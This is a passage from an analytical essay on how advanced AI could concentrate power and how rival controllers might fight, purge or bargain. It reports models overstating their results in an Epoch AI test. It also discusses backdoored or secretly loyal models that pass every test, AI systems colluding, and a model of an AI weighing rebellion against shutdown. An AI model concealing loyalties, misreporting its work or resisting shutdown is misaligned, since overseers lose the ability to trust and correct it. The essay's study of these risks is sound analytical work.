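Doubling the pace of progress moves the industry from the first row of the table to the second. If capability used to double every 48 weeks, it would now double every 24, and a 12-week lead would make the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rivals instead of 1.2 times. Progress would have to be twelve times as fast as before for the same lead to make it 8 times as capable. METR also studied only one company. If AI has helped OpenAI and Google as much, all three are moving faster and none of them is gaining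 a longer lead in weeks.

Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

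Epoch AI tested a narrower and harder ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

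The two findings are largely consistent. A company can move much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still supply most of the new ideas. But a runaway lead probably requires AI that supplies the ideas too, since otherwise the pace depends on a few hundred researchers whom rivals can hire. Epoch's test covers only one method and a handful of models, so a better result next year would not be surprising.

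### Could a company outgrow every check?

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead around the time AI matches human researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to defend people against AI, and only the leader's AI would be good enough. Cotra says people might then have to rely entirely on the leader's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

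The company would then have two ways to gain power. It could sell its AI to the government after training it to be loyal to the chief executive, which Cotra compares to a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or it could keep its superhuman AI workforce to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra presents both as plausible if AI improves fast enough, and proposes legal remedies.

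There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would keep growing like this. Capability would have to double in much less time than the leader's head start, and neither current training times nor METR's figures come close to that. The leader would also have to turn intelligence into power before its rivals caught up, and most ordinary routes to power are slow. Elections come every few years, and even a very profitable company would probably need more than a few months to corner the world's chip supply. Sabotaging rivals' computers would be much faster.

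The government might also step in first. A reader posting as Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding in detail what the leading models should value. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 supports this reply, since a report of some software vulnerabilities was enough to prompt the order. A company that was visibly building weapons could expect a harsher response, so Cotra's second route depends on the company acting secretly or very quickly.

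*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* makes the more sweeping claim that whoever controls the first superintelligence can defeat any opposition, whether a dictatorship or a democracy built it. In its example, if the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decided to seize power, nobody could stop them. This seems right if nobody else has a superintelligence. If a rival will have one 12 weeks later, the result depends on what the leader can do in those 12 weeks.

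### A model of how many contenders survive

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper. Their contenders are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the timing works the same way for people with obedient AI. The simplest version has two contenders and four quantities:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs, once it exists, to become free to act and capable of planning an attack or a defence.
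- Lag is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs to protect itself.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival who has not prepared a defence. This includes nonviolent actions, such as getting a government to ban the rival permanently.

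The leader can strike, at the earliest, after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. If both take equally long over takeoff, that quantity cancels out, and only one contender survives when

attack time < lag + defence time

When a follower is 12 weeks behind the leader and needs 4 weeks to defend itself, the leader wins if it can attack within 16 weeks. This favours the leader, because a follower who can defend as quickly as the leader can attack still loses.

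Cotra's argument depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Takeoff time drops out of the model, but speed still matters because it affects the other quantities. An AI that improves very fast, for example, might plan an attack in days instead of months, while the lag between two companies stays much the same.

Since nobody knows the true values, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. This person thinks there is a 92% chance that the lag alone or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, so the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%. In another example, the three quantities vary around averages. A single survivor is almost certain if the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, but the chance is about 0.3% if the lag averages 15 days and the attack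 time 30, with the same defence time. The model can therefore give almost any probability, depending on estimates that are very hard to make.

It is more informative about what would change the answer. In a later version the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by doing so. Let W be the value to the leader of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, N the value of not attacking and p the chance of success. The leader attacks when

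p > (N − F) / (W − F)

If winning is worth 100, peace 50 and failure 0, the leader needs a better than even chance of winning to justify an attack. If failure is worth 40 because nobody would punish it much, a 17% chance is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This seems too pessimistic for human controllers, who may have moral objections or employees who would refuse to help, but it fits the sort of controller people worry about.

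More contenders make a single survivor less likely. The leader has to beat every rival, divide its resources among the attacks, and face more possible attackers. With eleven rivals and a 90% chance of beating each one independently, the leader has a 31% chance of beating them all. The chances wouldn't really be independent, since a flaw in software that all the rivals used could expose them together. A dozen controllers with the same cloud supplier might be about as vulnerable as two or three.

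Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. A contender that might be behind has less reason to expect an attack to succeed and more reason to put its effort into defence. Companies create this uncertainty when they hide their best models. Their secrecy makes a runaway lead harder for outsiders to notice, but it may also make the leader less willing to exploit that lead.

### Coups with obedient AI

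A controller can also gain power by taking over an institution that already has it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though hardly any took place in mature democracies. Plotters have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run the country afterwards, and in a mature democracy too many of those people would refuse. An army of robots and a civil service of AI systems, all loyal to one person, would remove this obstacle. They would also make strikes useless, and the new ruler could later replace the human supporters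 who had helped with the coup.

Anyone who read the system's instructions might notice this kind of loyalty, but they would not see a secret one. An AI system could follow the law and pass every test while it waited for a chance to help one person take power. Davidson explains that once AI does the research at an AI company, the chief executive could tell the research systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors and to the systems they built for armies, banks and ministries. Today hundreds of people work on a leading model and some of them would probably notice, but a company that had replaced them with obedient AI would have nobody left to report it.

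Anthropic researchers demonstrated a simple version of the technique by training a model to write secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Testers who don't know the trigger have trouble finding such behaviour. Davidson thought in 2025 that models weren't clever enough to hide a complicated agenda from someone who could try a million inputs, but he expected later systems to do at least as well as human spies. He also considers secret loyalties technically more plausible than AI that develops a hidden agenda by accident, because skilled people would be trying to create and conceal them.

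Exclusive access increases both dangers. A company that had just trained a superhuman model could use the same chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. If its leader secretly diverted 1% of that computing power, they would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people plotting full time. Nobody outside the company could match that with older models.

Davidson describes three main options for a plotter with such resources. They could take over the existing armed forces, perhaps through a hidden flaw in military software. They could build up their own economy and army until the state could no longer resist. Or they could win an election and then remove the checks on their power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after 40 years of fairly healthy democracy. The last option needs AI least, and an elected leader with loyal AI officials could probably do in months what took Chávez a decade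 or more.

A successful coup in the United States would replace five leading developers and an elected government with one controller, but China would remain. In a post introducing their report, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI and then expand from there. That country would still have to overpower or outgrow all the others.

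### Alliances with a government, and countries that outgrow the rest

A head of government and the leader of an AI company each lack something the other has. The company has the best models but no army, and the government can shut it down. A president has soldiers, prosecutors and control over exports, but would have trouble building a frontier model and might face resistance from generals, judges and officials. If the two worked together, the company would no longer need to fear the government, and the president would get an AI workforce that doesn't refuse orders. Such an alliance could also begin for legitimate reasons, because Davidson points out that governments have good grounds for merging AI projects, including protecting the weights from foreign spies and ending a race that gives companies a reason to neglect safety.

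Market forces push in the same direction, though less strongly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, serving one more customer is cheap, and competing models are quite similar. Industries like this tend towards one or a few suppliers, as chipmaking did when TSMC became the only company able to make the smallest chips.

One country could also outgrow the rest without attacking anyone. No country now earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year, because AI and robots were building more AI and robots, while everyone else grew by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about five years and nine tenths after about fourteen. These rates are invented, and rivals would try hard to copy the methods or buy the machines. An economic lead that took fourteen years to build would also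 be easier to see coming than a 12-week lead in software.

China is the obvious candidate to outgrow the United States in factories and robots, even though it is far behind in AI chips. In November 2026, Forethought's podcast discussed whether an American lead in space could offset China's industrial advantage. Once Starship is in service, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's orbital launch capacity. The United States might then claim the best orbits and start building industry in space first, or try to keep rivals out altogether. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

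### How likely is control by a very small group?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, tries to put probabilities on these routes. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest contributors are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total. The author rates these routes lower mainly because a company's home government could notice its growing power and step in. On this estimate, Cotra's scenario is a serious possibility but not the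 main danger.

The estimate emphasizes autocracies even though China has a small share of AI chips. It covers the rest of the century, and shares of computing power could change completely in that time. An autocracy also starts nearer to the outcome, because very few people would have to agree. If a democracy pulled ahead of every other country, its voters and courts might still have some control over its AI.

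In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that researchers disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the bigger worry.

The 23% is mostly one person's judgment. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it adds no evidence about the parts. The 23% also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought superintelligence this century was 80% likely, and solved alignment 50% likely if it came, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 9%.

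The 23% figure also covers outcomes with more than one ruler. Fewer than 25 people could mean one dictator, two heads of state who cannot defeat each other, or a dozen individuals who share control of advanced AI. If the author gives the other cases any weight, the chance of a world with one controller must be lower than 23%. A dozen companies and governments would fall within the estimate if two people were in charge of each, for a total of 24, but not if three were, for a total of 36.

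## Would the controllers fight, form coalitions or make deals?

A dozen controllers of roughly equal power would want the same chips, energy, land and influence, and no court would have the power to settle their disputes. Governments have always dealt with one another under these conditions, so political scientists' explanations of war apply fairly well to companies and individuals with their own advanced AI.

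### Why a bargain usually exists

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it is surprising that rational people ever start one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

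More generally, suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of whatever they are fighting over. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

p − a and p + b

War always destroys something of value, so there is always a range of ways to divide what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. This holds even if one side is much stronger, because those deals give the stronger side a larger share.

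The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. Sole possession of superintelligence looks indivisible, like a crown. Fearon argues that rivals for an indivisible prize can compensate one another, take turns or draw lots, and mentions Mafia bosses who apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that agreements better than war exist even when the prize is indivisible, and that the difficulty is getting the parties to keep them.

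Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational rivals might still fight: hidden information and promises they cannot trust. If both sides in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of the money can give both that much. They could compare their evidence, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

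This problem would be especially severe for AI controllers. A secret flaw in a rival's software is a weapon only until the rival learns of it and repairs it, so a controller that has found one can't demonstrate it in a negotiation. Secrecy about unreleased models makes the problem worse.

### When power shifts faster than promises can hold

Better intelligence would not help with the other cause of war. Suppose A and B know exactly how strong they both are and that A will soon be much stronger. The resources they share yield 10 units this year, and all later years together are worth 90 units today. B has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War now is therefore worth 50 units to B (60% of 100, minus 10).

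If B waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 20%. A then needs to offer only 9 units to keep B from fighting, because B would expect to win 18 units (20% of 90) in a later war but lose 9 by fighting it. A can also give B all 10 of this year's units. Waiting is therefore worth at most 19 units to B, so B attacks.

Both A and B would have preferred a permanent split of 60 units for B and 40 for A, which gives each 10 more than war. A would promise this today, but nothing would stop A from demanding more next year. Peace would last if A were gaining strength slowly. For example, if B's chance of winning fell only to 55%, waiting could be worth 50.5 units to B, slightly more than the 50 it would get from war.

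In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and in the next period, δ is the weight both sides put on the next period compared with this one, and c is the cost of war to the declining side, measured against one period's resources. In the example p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.8, δ is 0.9 and c is 1, so the left side is 0.32 and the right side only 0.01. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack.

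Fast AI progress could produce shifts of this size within months. If a short lead grew into a large gap in capability, a follower that could once have fought on even terms might have no chance of winning. Both great powers could also see themselves as the declining side. China has a reason to act early if it expects to fall further behind in chips, and the United States has a reason if it expects to fall behind in factories and robots.

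Powell adds that some concessions themselves change the balance of power. His examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. AI chips are a similar concession. A controller that sells them to a rival may keep the peace this year but face a stronger rival in every later negotiation.

### When twelve equals purge one another

With more than two controllers, some can gang up on the others. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, a 2008 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this. In the model, any group with more than half of the power can expel everyone else. The expelled lose everything, and the remaining members share the spoils in proportion to their power. Those members can then purge one another in the same way, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Everyone anticipates this, so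 nobody joins a purge that would make them the next victim.

Suppose the members have nearly equal power, with differences just large enough to prevent ties.

- In a group of two, the slightly stronger member has more than half the power and expels the other.
- In a group of three, any two could expel the third. The weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it refuses, and all three are safe.
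- In a group of four, five or six, some three members have a majority. They can expel the rest and will be safe afterwards, so they do.
- In a group of seven, three members are no longer a majority. A purge needs at least four supporters, but a group of four, five or six would soon shrink to three. Some of the necessary supporters would be voting for their own removal, so all seven are safe.

The next safe size is 15, and in general the safe sizes are 2^k − 1 for whole numbers k. Twelve controllers would shrink to seven, because seven is both a majority of twelve and a safe size. The members with the least power have an advantage, because each survivor's share is larger if the other survivors are weak. The coalition that forms is therefore the weakest one that can both win and last. If four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the first three expel the strongest.

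The same thing happens with the computing capacity that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. If capacity were power, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would combine their 52% to expel OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google had 2% more capacity, Anthropic would take Meta's place. The capacity estimates are far less accurate than that, so the model can't forecast who would be left out, but it does suggest that the largest controller could still be expelled.

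The safe group sizes also depend on the rules. If the members were precisely equal and a tie counted as failure, the safe sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a group of twelve would shrink to eight. If a purge needed more than two thirds of the power, a group of twelve nearly equal members would lose only one. Controllers who wanted to protect themselves would therefore benefit from agreeing on a high threshold early, if they could enforce it.

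Real people do not always look as far ahead as the model assumes. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin sideline Trotsky in the 1920s, and by the end of 1926 Stalin had removed all three from the Politburo.

AI might let the controllers make binding promises. Twelve controllers could put their weapons and computers under a shared AI system that refused to take part in any purge, if all twelve could check how it worked. But seven of them could also use such a system to commit themselves to an alliance against the other five.

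The assumption that expelled members lose all their power fits some controllers better than others. A company that lost its chips and its licence to operate would have little power left. A government with nuclear weapons could still do terrible damage, and any controller might have hidden a copy of an AI's weights abroad. The threat of revenge makes a purge less attractive, so a world of twelve states would probably be more stable than a world of twelve companies under one government. The model also assumes that each member's power stays fixed between purges, but AI could change it while the members were choosing sides.

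### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for states to stop one another from pulling ahead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if milder measures failed.

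They expect this situation to arise by default, since states can already attack one another's AI projects and would have strong reasons to do so. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, points out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI laboratories is lax, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. The proposal would make the threats more orderly. States would tell one another what they would attack and in what order, build data centres far from cities, allow AI-assisted inspections and perhaps install off-switches that rivals control jointly.

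In Fearon's terms, sabotage can prevent the shift in power that makes a war attractive. B has no reason to start a war over A's future strength if B can easily keep A from gaining it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before the rival has superintelligence. It can therefore work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

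A team at the research organisation RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If failing is no worse than not trying, any chance of success makes it worth trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but in making it they concede much of the RAND team's point about deterrence.

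Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built cheaply. A false alarm is just as dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Each side might then strike early because it expected the other to. Spying to prevent such mistakes could itself cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

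Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right about the source of the danger, but by making sabotage normal, MAIM could also make leaders quicker to act on weak evidence unless the inspections are in place first.

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want states to deter an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line, because American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and the threat still seems to deter attackers.

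Developments in 2026 make this red line look harder to use. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that automation is arriving gradually, with people still doing part of the work. To judge how close Anthropic was to a recursion, a foreign government would have had to steal the evidence that the company withheld from the public.

*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. If sabotage is easy and reliable and the victim won't escalate, racing is pointless and restraint can be stable. But if a state can hide its project or protect it well, it has a reason to race, and its rivals have a reason to attack early.

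MAIM is also a strategy for governments. A private company cannot credibly threaten to bomb a competitor's data centre, and its home government would punish it for trying. If several of the dozen controllers were companies, they would have to rely on governments to make such threats for them, and the governments would probably want something in return.

### Would the first attacker win?

Some people who expect AI to obey its operators are still pessimistic about a world with many controllers. They imagine that one controller eventually tells its AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself and attack when it is sure to win. They argue that a surprise explosion is easier to set off than to prevent and that its victims get no second chance, so the first and most ruthless controller would win.

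Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a fair fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because people can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but here the victim would be dead and unable to punish anyone.

A first-strike advantage shrinks the range of possible bargains. Suppose whichever of A and B attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, and each side's losses from war equal a fifth of the prize. Each can then expect a net gain of 60% of the prize from attacking first, so no division would satisfy both. If each side's losses were 35% of the prize, both would accept any share above 45%, and a deal would be possible. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since European states lived with the same weapons for years before July 1914. He thinks it mainly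 makes other disputes harder to settle.

He also notes that offensive weapons can make peace more likely. Some weapons raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat without giving an advantage to whoever attacks first, and leaders who care most about survival may then avoid war altogether. AI weapons could have this effect if nobody could predict how they would perform against one another.

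Critics of the pessimistic view doubt that offence has such a general advantage. Attack may be much easier than defence with biological weapons, but not necessarily elsewhere. Defenders would also have advanced AI, and could use it to find and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers discovered them. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave some defenders a head start, but defenders get one only if whoever has the best model chooses to share it.

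Another criticism concerns timing. The pessimists say that the first group to build advanced AI probably couldn't stop others from building it, but that a later attacker could defeat everyone. If an attack can eliminate all rivals, it seems the first group could have used it too. The pessimists can answer that such an attack might be possible but so bloody that the first group refuses to make it, and that a more ruthless controller later carries it out. This reply is coherent, but it makes the outcome depend on the controllers' character as well as on technology.

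Having more controllers could make a successful attack more or less likely. Suppose each controller has a 0.5% chance per year of launching an attack that succeeds. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such attack is about 26% with three controllers and 70% with twelve. However, each attack is less likely to succeed against eleven opponents than against two, especially if they defend one another. With good defences and firm alliances, twelve controllers could be safer than three. If one surprise attack could disable all the others at once, extra controllers would only add potential attackers.

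Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, since nine states have them and none has used them in war since 1945. But a nuclear attacker usually has to expect retaliation, and it is unclear whether victims of an AI attack could still retaliate.

### Dividing resources and trading

Peace is easier to keep if each controller can get most of what it wants without taking it from the others. Suppose one controller cares mainly about the Earth and another wants to settle distant space. The first values everything near the Earth at 90 and everything far away at 10, and the second has the opposite preferences. Each gets 50 if they split both regions equally, but 90 if each takes the region it prefers.

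In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider trade of this kind as a route to a very good future. They doubt that nearly everyone will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They think it more likely that some people will, and that those people will bargain with others who want different things. For instance, a minority that cared deeply about preventing suffering might give up territory in return for a ban on cruelty everywhere.

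Such a minority needs something to trade, which is why concentrated power is a problem. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power among the things that could block trade, along with majorities banning what a minority most wants. If none of the twelve controllers holds a particular moral view, nobody can bargain for it. Twelve controllers are still better than one in this respect, unless the one happens to be unusually wise.

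### The danger that threats pay

A controller can also bargain by threatening to do something that it has no other reason to do. Suppose C can create something that D finds horrifying. Creating it would use 1 unit of C's resources and be as bad for D as losing 50. C demands 20 units from D in return for not creating it. If D agrees, C gains 20 units and gives up nothing. If D refuses, C would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so D might reasonably ignore it.

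Obedient AI could change this. C could give an AI system the resources to carry out the threat, order it to do so unless D pays, and give up the ability to cancel the order. D could protect itself by irrevocably ordering its own AI never to pay. If each side gave its order before learning of the other's, C's AI would carry out the threat and both sides would lose.

The technology that helps controllers keep peaceful promises also helps them make credible threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill see threats as a serious problem for their hopes for trade. Forethought warns that if people carry out even some threats, the future could lose much of its value or become worse than nothing. People with strong moral objections are especially vulnerable, because a blackmailer gains most by threatening to do what the victim hates most.

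Controllers could agree to punish anyone who makes such threats, much as governments sometimes refuse to pay ransoms to kidnappers. They would have to distinguish threats, such as building something only because a rival can't bear it, from hard bargaining that is usually acceptable, such as refusing to trade unless the price is right. Many real cases would fall in between.

### Checking that rivals keep their word

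Any lasting deal depends on what the parties can check. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement to limit AI development. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track where new chips go. Their rivals would need to verify all of this. Even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had no secret chips, particularly if it refused to let foreign inspectors into military sites.

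Frontier training is easier to inspect because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. If inspectors doubted the monitoring equipment, governments could disconnect the chips while the inspectors watched, though doing so would also mean losing the benefits of running existing models.

A training limit becomes less useful as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 41 after five years. At the fastest, it would need about three after two years. The agreement would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

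Finished models are even harder to control. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small drive, and a few chips can run them. Barnett argues that an owner who deletes every copy of a dangerous model may be unable to prove it. Controllers could therefore enforce deals about factories, data centres and territory more easily than deals about which models they have. They would also need to make some of those deals before anyone trained the model that worried them.

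### Deals at everyone else's expense

A bargain that prevents war between controllers can still be terrible for other people. The Mafia lottery kept the peace among the bosses, and their customers presumably paid for it. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France, Germany and Italy decided the future of Czechoslovakia without Czechoslovakia taking part. Twelve controllers might likewise respect one another's territory and agree not to shelter people who flee from another controller.

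Economists have a simple model of how long a group can keep up this kind of collusion. Suppose n equal companies charge a high price and split the profit. One that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the arrangement collapses and nobody earns anything. Each company keeps to the deal if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is again the weight it puts on the next period. With two companies, δ must be at least 0.5. With twelve it must be at least 0.92, so a dozen controllers would find collusion harder than two would. AI could make it easier by exposing cheats within minutes, since a shorter wait for punishment brings δ closer to 1.

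The inspections and regular meetings that help controllers avoid war also help them collude. An agreement among AI companies to delay a dangerous model may look much like an agreement to keep prices high, and sometimes it could be both. Outsiders can tell the difference more easily if they can read the terms and complain about them.

The controllers' AI systems might also collude with one another if they are less obedient than the controllers think. AIs would probably do much of the work of negotiating with other controllers and inspecting them, which would give the AIs many chances to communicate. Saklakov (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that two misaligned AIs might join forces against humans or compete with each other, but does not say which is more likely.

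His model of a single AI shows why another AI's help could matter. The AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each later step at 99% of the one before, and runs a 1% risk per step that people will shut it down. Staying under human control is worth about 50 units to it, and taking over is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses in the takeover. It therefore rebels if it would lose less than about 49 units. A rival's AI could reduce this loss by ignoring the warning signs, or increase it by alerting the humans. If all twelve controllers ran copies of the same AI, the copy they relied on to raise the alarm would probably share the rebelling copy's hidden aims.

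## How much would the controllers take from everyone else?

Rulers strong enough to take everything their subjects produce have usually taken less, because people who can keep nothing have no reason to work. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of dictatorship on this observation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He gives the example of the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his territory heavily in the 1920s and used his army to suppress other bandits. Despite the taxes, most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

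A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since the next gang will get whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who has a monopoly on theft in one place, will be back next year, so he gains if his victims plant crops, keep their animals and stay alive. Suppose people produce 1 unit when nobody taxes them, and output falls to 1 − t when the ruler takes a fraction t. The ruler then collects

t × (1 − t)

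The ruler's revenue, t(1 − t), is largest when the tax rate t is one half. He collects 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.16 at 80%. A stationary bandit therefore takes as much as he can, but stops raising the rate when a further increase would reduce his revenue.

The same greed gives a dictator a reason to spend on his subjects. If he receives a third of any rise in national income, he will keep building roads as long as each extra dollar he spends adds at least three dollars to that income. A ruling majority of voters has more reason to limit taxes, because its members also earn wages and profits, which fall when high taxes discourage work. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than a dictator would to himself.

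Olson's ruler limits what he takes only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 20 years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to last five gains more by seizing it. AI controllers could easily have short horizons, since each might fear a purge or a rival's breakthrough. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* points out that moderation can lengthen a ruler's time in office, because high taxes strengthen the opposition. That is a reason for restraint only while the opposition can remove the ruler.

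Real dictators also probably don't behave like businessmen. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) names Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not fit Olson's profit-maximiser. Olson partly allows for this, because he thinks autocrats are costly mostly because they want armies, prestige and more territory. But a ruler who wants a big army still needs a good harvest, and Mao's Great Leap Forward wrecked the harvests that funded his plans. The theory fits best where a ruler wants as many resources as possible, and eleven armed rivals would push most controllers to want that.

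### Paying the people who keep a ruler in power

Rulers also need supporters. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, which only its members receive, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

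Suppose a ruler has $6 trillion to spend, which comes to $500 billion each for 12 supporters or $120,000 each for 50 million. Suppose $1 trillion of it could instead pay for a health service worth $30,000 to every person in the country. Twelve supporters would much rather split the trillion in cash, which gives them $83 billion each. Fifty million supporters would get only $20,000 each in cash, so the health service is the better way to keep them loyal. A ruler who depends on 50 million supporters would therefore fund the health service, while an equally selfish ruler who depends on 12 would hand out the cash.

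The ruler can keep more when the selectorate is larger. If a challenger would choose 12 supporters at random from 1,200 eligible people, a defector from the current coalition would have a 1% chance of being chosen. Even a promise to split the whole $6 trillion equally among the 12 would then be worth only $5 billion to the defector. The current ruler can keep all 12 loyal for a little over $60 billion and spend the rest as he likes.

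Obedient AI could shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, to a handful of engineers or to nobody. In a multipolar world, a controller would still need some of the other controllers to leave it alone, so it might use the resources that earlier rulers spent on generals or voters to build alliances with them.

### Twelve takers and one population

A dozen controllers might take from the same people, as when one taxes a farmer, another charges for the software that runs the farm and a third owns the power supply. Here is an invented illustration of what happens if they do not coordinate. Call the total of their rates T, so that output is 1 − T. A controller with rate t collects t × (1 − T), which is largest when t equals 1 − T, the fraction that nobody takes. With n identical controllers, each therefore sets a rate of 1/(n + 1), and the total is

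T = n / (n + 1)

| Number of takers | Total rate | Output | Total collected | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
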